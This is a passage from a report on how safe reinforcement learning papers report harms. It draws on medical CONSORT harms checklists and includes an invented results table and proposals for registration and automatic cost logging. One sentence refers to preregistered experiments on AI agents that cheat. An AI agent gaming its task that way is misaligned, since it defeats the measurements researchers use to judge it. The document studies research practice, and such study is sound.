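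Because many harms are missing from trial articles, the norm on **omitted results** is that authors should list anything they measured but didn't publish, explain why, and say where readers can find it. For a learning method, the list would include results at other thresholds, results on abandoned tasks, and costs for each kind of hazard. Researchers who publish only Safety Gym's combined cost may already have the separate costs.

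Storage is no longer much of a reason to leave out per-episode data. Ten runs of 500 million steps contain about 5 million episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. Saving the return, cost and length of every episode as four-byte numbers would take about 60 megabytes.

Authors may object more strongly that full reporting penalises honesty. If one paper lists its worst episodes and failed runs while another lists only averages, the first paper's method looks worse even if it is safer. This is true as long as disclosure is voluntary, and a list of norms can't fix it. Reviewers can reduce the penalty by treating a missing figure as unknown rather than good. Authors can also reduce it, since they usually run the older methods themselves and can publish the same full record for those, including any bad episodes. The first authors to follow the norms would still take a risk, particularly if reviewers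 compared their results with older papers that omitted these measures.

Reporting **harm beside reward in the abstract** is important because many people read nothing else. In medicine, they may not have access to the full article. Research on learning methods is usually free to read, but people lack the time. Junqueira and colleagues want abstracts to include the important harms, or to say that the researchers found none or didn't look for any.

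This would change the driving study's abstract, which reports the improvement on the hardest setting and calls it conditional, but omits the worse result on the easiest setting. There, the share of very costly episodes rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, with an interval for the increase from 5.3 to 35.3 points. The main table includes this result, and the introduction mentions that performance got worse. The result comes from only three seeds per method, compared with ten on the hardest setting, which is a reason to describe it cautiously. Adding a clause such as "but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on Easy" to the abstract would have been enough.

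The last norm is to replace **the word "safe"** with the result it stands for. Even Junqueira and colleagues, who object to the word, find it hard to avoid. Several of their own examples of good reporting contain "safety", each with a bracketed note saying that "harms" would be better. "Safe reinforcement learning" is too well established as the name of a field to change, but authors can still describe a result as "kept its average cost below 25", which is only a few words longer than "is safe". Their titles would be less attractive, which may matter to them more than the extra words.

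### A minimum results table

A small table is enough to meet these norms, as in the following invented example. Researchers compare a new method with PPO-Lagrangian on a navigation task in which every unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost and the limit on average episode cost is 25. They train each method with ten seeds, for 10 million steps per seed, and test every final policy on 200 episodes of 1,000 steps.

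| Measure | PPO-Lagrangian | New method | Difference (95% interval) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 30.0 | 33.0 | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | +10% |
| Final average episode cost (95% interval) | 22.0 (19.1 to 24.9) | 17.0 (13.4 to 20.6) | −5.0 (−9.3 to −0.7) | −23% |
| Test episodes with a cost above 25 | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | −20 points (−26 to −14) | −67% |
| Mean cost of each seed's worst 5% of test episodes | 60 | 180 | +120 (50 to 190) | +200% |
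| Test episodes with a cost above 100 | 0 of 2,000 | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | +3.0 points (0.8 to 5.2) | Undefined |
| Unsafe steps per 1,000 training steps | 30 | 41 | +11 (6 to 16) | +37% |
| Training steps in the analysed runs | 100 million | 100 million | | |
| Seeds analysed (started) | 10 (10) | 10 (11; one simulator crash) | | |

The final cost has an interval for each method as well as for the difference because readers will also compare each method's cost with the limit of 25. All the intervals are based on the ten seeds, so they describe how the results might vary if someone trained the methods again. The interval for episodes above 100 needs some caution because the calculation treats PPO-Lagrangian's rate as exactly zero. PPO-Lagrangian had no such episodes in any seed, but its true rate may be higher.

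The two rows for very costly episodes overlap, so a paper short of space could drop one. The mean of the worst 5% reflects how bad those episodes were. The share above 100, four times the limit, is easier to understand, and Tetteh and Fleming use the same cutoff. Testing both methods takes 4 million steps, or 2% of the 200 million used for training.

A table with five measures of harm also gives authors more results to choose from. Suppose two methods are equally dangerous and each measure has a 2.5% chance of making the new one look significantly safer. If the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would make it look safer would be 12%. They are related, so the real chance is lower, but an author could still focus the abstract on whichever measure looked best.

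Trials limit this by naming one primary outcome in advance, and a learning paper can do the same with its main harm measure. The fixed table also stops authors from leaving out rows they dislike. It would also help to require the abstract to report the main harm measure and any other harm in the table for which the new method is worse across the whole interval. This would prevent authors from leaving out a clear deterioration while still letting them choose which improvement to emphasise.

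Suppose the authors in the example had named final average cost as their main harm measure. Their results permit this sentence:

> With a limit of 25 on average episode cost and ten seeds per method, the new method achieved 10% higher return than PPO-Lagrangian (33 versus 30) at a lower final cost (17 versus 22). However, it had 37% more unsafe steps during training, and 3% of its test episodes had a cost above 100, while none of PPO-Lagrangian's did.

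They don't permit this one:

> The new method is safer than PPO-Lagrangian, cutting constraint violations by 67% while earning 10% more reward.

Both percentages in the second sentence are in the table. The 67% is the fall in the number of test episodes above the limit. The new method had 1.1 million more unsafe steps than PPO-Lagrangian across the ten training runs, and its worst test episodes had three times the cost, but a reader would probably take the 67% to mean that the robot did less harm overall. A user who trains in a simulator might still prefer the new method for its lower average if each unsafe step wears out a gearbox slightly, but should prefer PPO-Lagrangian if a cost above 100 means that the robot has burned out a motor. The first sentence is about three times as long as the second, but it gives the user the information needed to choose in either case.

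## Whether reporting rules change what authors report

Reporting rules improve papers only if authors follow them. Medicine has had a separate checklist for reporting harms since 2004, and researchers have found that its effect is small.

### Two decades with a harms checklist

In the reviews that Junqueira and colleagues collected, the share of trials that met an item of the 2004 checklist ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the item. Reporting improved only slightly after the checklist came out. Even among the later trials, half of the items were each met by at most 50% of trials.

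*Anti-epileptic drug harms* gives scores for 152 trials of epilepsy drugs on 23 criteria based on the checklist. The average trial met 11.3 criteria, and none met all 23. Trials published after the checklist met 0.6 more on average (95% interval −0.9 to 1.8), so reporting may have improved or slightly worsened.

The 2013 review *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, by Alex Hodkinson and colleagues, covered seven assessments of almost 800 trials and found large differences between them. None of 41 hypertension trials adequately defined adverse events, compared with 59% of 102 drug trials in five leading general journals. The review did not examine change over time, and Hodkinson and colleagues regard it as a description of reporting in general, not as a test of the checklist.

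More recent measurements come mostly from small specialties. Behroozian, Ripan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, scored 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. The median trial met 33% of the items that applied to it. Twenty-six trials reported nothing about harms, 21 stated that none occurred, and 11 reported some. Colcott, Guerin and colleagues (2024), in *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, found a median of 50% in eight trials that combined psychotherapy with the drug MDMA.

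The two medians measure different things. Behroozian and colleagues used the whole merged 2022 checklist, including items such as random assignment, while Colcott and colleagues used only its 17 harms items. For those 17 items, the published counts give about 19% for the nose surgery trials and 49% for the MDMA trials.

Neither figure represents medicine as a whole, and reviewers may choose fields where they already suspect a problem. The figures also don't test the 2022 guideline, since only three of the nose surgery trials appeared after it. But other small fields look similar. According to *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer*, 34 of 63 studies reported nothing about adverse events, and the other 29 covered a median of 1.5 checklist items.

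A high score doesn't guarantee useful information either. Behroozian and colleagues gave all 58 trials credit for an interpretation "balancing benefits and harms", including the 26 that reported nothing about harms. The highest-scoring MDMA trial met 64% of the items, but apart from psychiatric and heart problems, it generally listed drug-related events only if they affected more than 10% of patients.

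### Why the checklist had so little effect

Few journals told authors to use the CONSORT harms extension. Junqueira and colleagues report that more than 500 medical journals endorse the main CONSORT checklist, but only a small fraction endorse its extensions. Hodkinson and colleagues cite a survey that found online instructions at 41 health journals. Nineteen mentioned the main checklist, and none mentioned the harms extension.

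Items with several parts made compliance even harder. In urology, 22% of trial reports stated when researchers had collected harm data, 6% explained how researchers decided whether the treatment had caused the harm, and none gave rules for stopping the trial, although one item required all three.

It is also plausible that authors regarded a separate document as optional, but the measurements of published articles can't show what authors were thinking. Hodkinson and colleagues could not tell whether authors were unaware of the extension or whether journals and reviewers had failed to apply it.

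It is also unclear how much a journal's endorsement helps. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which endorsing journals had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items of the main checklist. They caution that this doesn't prove endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have better editors or attract more careful authors. In the nose surgery trials, the average score was 38% in endorsing journals and 34% in the others, a difference chance could easily explain.

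Randomised experiments avoid that problem. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. The first included 510 manuscripts reporting trial results at seven journals. Reviewers of a randomly chosen half received an email listing ten important and often neglected CONSORT items, asking them to check these and request anything missing from authors. Assessors who didn't know the group assignments then scored the 243 manuscripts that were published.

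The published articles adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. The interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. In the second experiment, on articles describing planned trials, the figures were 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without. Both main results combine ten items, so they don't isolate the effect on harms. They are still good evidence that reminding reviewers has little effect when reviewers can ignore the reminder and editors can accept the paper anyway.

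### What CONSORT 2025 adopted

Junqueira and colleagues wanted to move harms into the main checklist, where more authors would see them. In their survey, 67% of respondents favoured this, and the CONSORT leadership agreed. The 2025 checklist carried out only part of the plan:

| Addition in CONSORT Harms 2022 | Treatment in CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|
| Objectives for harms | Item 7 |
| How researchers defined and assessed harms | Item 15 (new) |
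| Statistical methods for harms | Item 21a |
| Follow-up dates for harms | Item 23a |
| Harms in the abstract | Not in the checklist's wording |
| How researchers found unplanned outcomes | No separate item, though item 15 covers unsystematic assessment |
| Reasons for omitting outcomes | No equivalent, though item 4 covers access to data |
| Explicit zeros | Only in the companion guide |

Item 27 also requires all harms in each group. But none of the three new items that Junqueira and colleagues wrote became a separate item. In the companion guide, Hopewell and colleagues tell authors to report systematically assessed harms even when no events occurred, and they strongly discourage frequency cut-offs. An author who reads only the 30 items would miss that advice. An expanded checklist that condenses the guide may help.

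Merging the lists solves the problem of journals endorsing the main checklist but ignoring the extension, though it doesn't make anyone enforce the merged list. The new version appeared in April 2025, and nobody seems to have measured yet whether it has changed how authors report harms.

### Registration and results databases

Registration creates a public record of the plan before the results exist. Many leading medical journals accept a trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. Discrepancies between registries and articles show that authors still change outcomes, but registration lets readers catch the changes. The requirement also doesn't reach every field, since only seven of the 58 nose surgery trials gave a registration number.

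A 2007 US law requires researchers to enter trial results, including adverse events, as well as the trial plan in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov. Colcott and colleagues compared the database entries for MDMA trials with journal articles on the same trials. For the five trials where they could compare non-serious events, the database listed 1,487 and the articles listed 661. For the eight trials where they could compare serious events, the database listed 13 and the articles listed 9.

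All four missing serious events happened to patients in the MDMA groups: a cancer that had spread to the nervous system, a broken collarbone, a fainting episode and suicidal behaviour. MDMA is unlikely to have caused the cancer, but a doctor would want to know about the suicidal behaviour.

This comparison is more informative than one between journals because both sides cover the same trials. The researchers had recorded the events but disclosed them in only one of the two places. A database gives readers another place to look, but it can't be credited with making the articles more complete. It can also be incomplete itself, as some of the MDMA trials had no entry or no results there.

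### What machine learning could borrow

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, already requires a checklist with every paper. It covers error bars and computing resources, including whether the project used more computing than the published experiments did, which could reveal tuning and failed runs. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The checklist has no question about harm during training.

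Evidence on the effect of such checklists is thin. When NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, the share of accepted papers with public code rose from about half to about three quarters. The conference also began encouraging authors to release code that year, so the checklist may not have been the cause. Releasing code helps others rerun an experiment, but it doesn't show whether authors also report results that make their method look worse.

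Researchers can already register their experiments. Speich and colleagues registered two on the Open Science Framework, a general research repository, after clinical registries refused them because they didn't measure anyone's health. Vaid's preregistered experiments on cheating agents, described earlier, show that AI researchers can do this too.

Registration alone wouldn't stop researchers from choosing the best of many simulated runs, because they could register the experiment afterwards. Suppose a method's true average cost is 30, over the threshold of 25, and the costs of individual runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The safest ten of 100 runs would have an average cost of about 13. Researchers could then register an experiment that lists only those ten seeds.

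A registry could prevent this by issuing the seeds after the authors deposit their code and definitions. The authors could still have run the method many times before, but the assigned seeds would be a fresh test.

Released training logs would be the nearest equivalent of a results database. They would let someone carry out the audit proposed earlier without asking each author for data. But authors can leave failed seeds out of the logs they choose to upload, just as they can in a paper, so conferences would need them to list every run they started and explain why any are missing from the results.

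Automatic logging relies least on authors' diligence. A benchmark's code already calculates the cost at every step, so it can also keep a running total. For each run, it could save a file with the number of steps, unsafe steps and episodes, the length of each episode, and whether the run finished. It could label evaluation episodes separately and print a standard results table from the files. The table would include the training cost, which authors now have to make an effort to report, unless they deliberately removed it.

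There is some reason to expect researchers to accept automatic harm logging as a default. Later benchmarks copied Safety Gym's threshold of 25, but several teams replaced its cost rate with their own measures. They might have reported the cost rate too if the software had printed it every time. This is only an anecdote, and no controlled study appears to have tested automatic harm logging.

Any errors in the cost signal would also appear in the log. Authors could train on a modified copy of the benchmark or delete the files of bad runs. An online service that numbered each run at the start would show which runs were missing, but someone would have to pay for it, and companies might refuse to reveal how many experiments they run. Logging is harder for language models because developers train them with their own software. A public benchmark can log its own tests, but only the developer, or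 a regulator with access, can log harm during training.

### Who could require what

| Measure | Who could require it | Likely cost | Evidence of an effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to reviewers | Journals and conferences | An email per reviewer | No clear improvement in two randomised experiments |
| Checklist with each paper | Journals and conferences | Perhaps an hour per paper | More complete reporting in endorsing journals, cause unproven |
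| Registration | Journals, conferences and funders | Some planning and, for simulations, new runs | Exposes changed outcomes but doesn't prevent them |
| Results database or training logs | Governments, funders and conferences | Data entry in medicine; mostly storage and labelling for simulations | More than twice as many non-serious events as in articles on five MDMA trials |
| Automatic logging | Benchmark maintainers | Probably a few days of programming, then maintenance | Untested |

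Benchmark maintainers could act first because they don't need authors or conferences to agree. A conference could then require the generated table for any paper that claims a safety improvement, and reject submissions without it unless the authors explain why they can't supply it. This rule would be easier to enforce than one requiring an adequate discussion of harms, because a program can quickly check that a file exists, while reviewers need time to judge a discussion and may disagree about it.

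Conferences could also test whether the rule works, using the design of Speich and colleagues. They could randomly choose half of the eligible submissions, require the table only for those, and have assessors score the harms reporting in every published paper. Speich and colleagues calculated that their first experiment needed 166 published articles. A single conference may not accept that many papers on safe learning, so several would probably have to take part.
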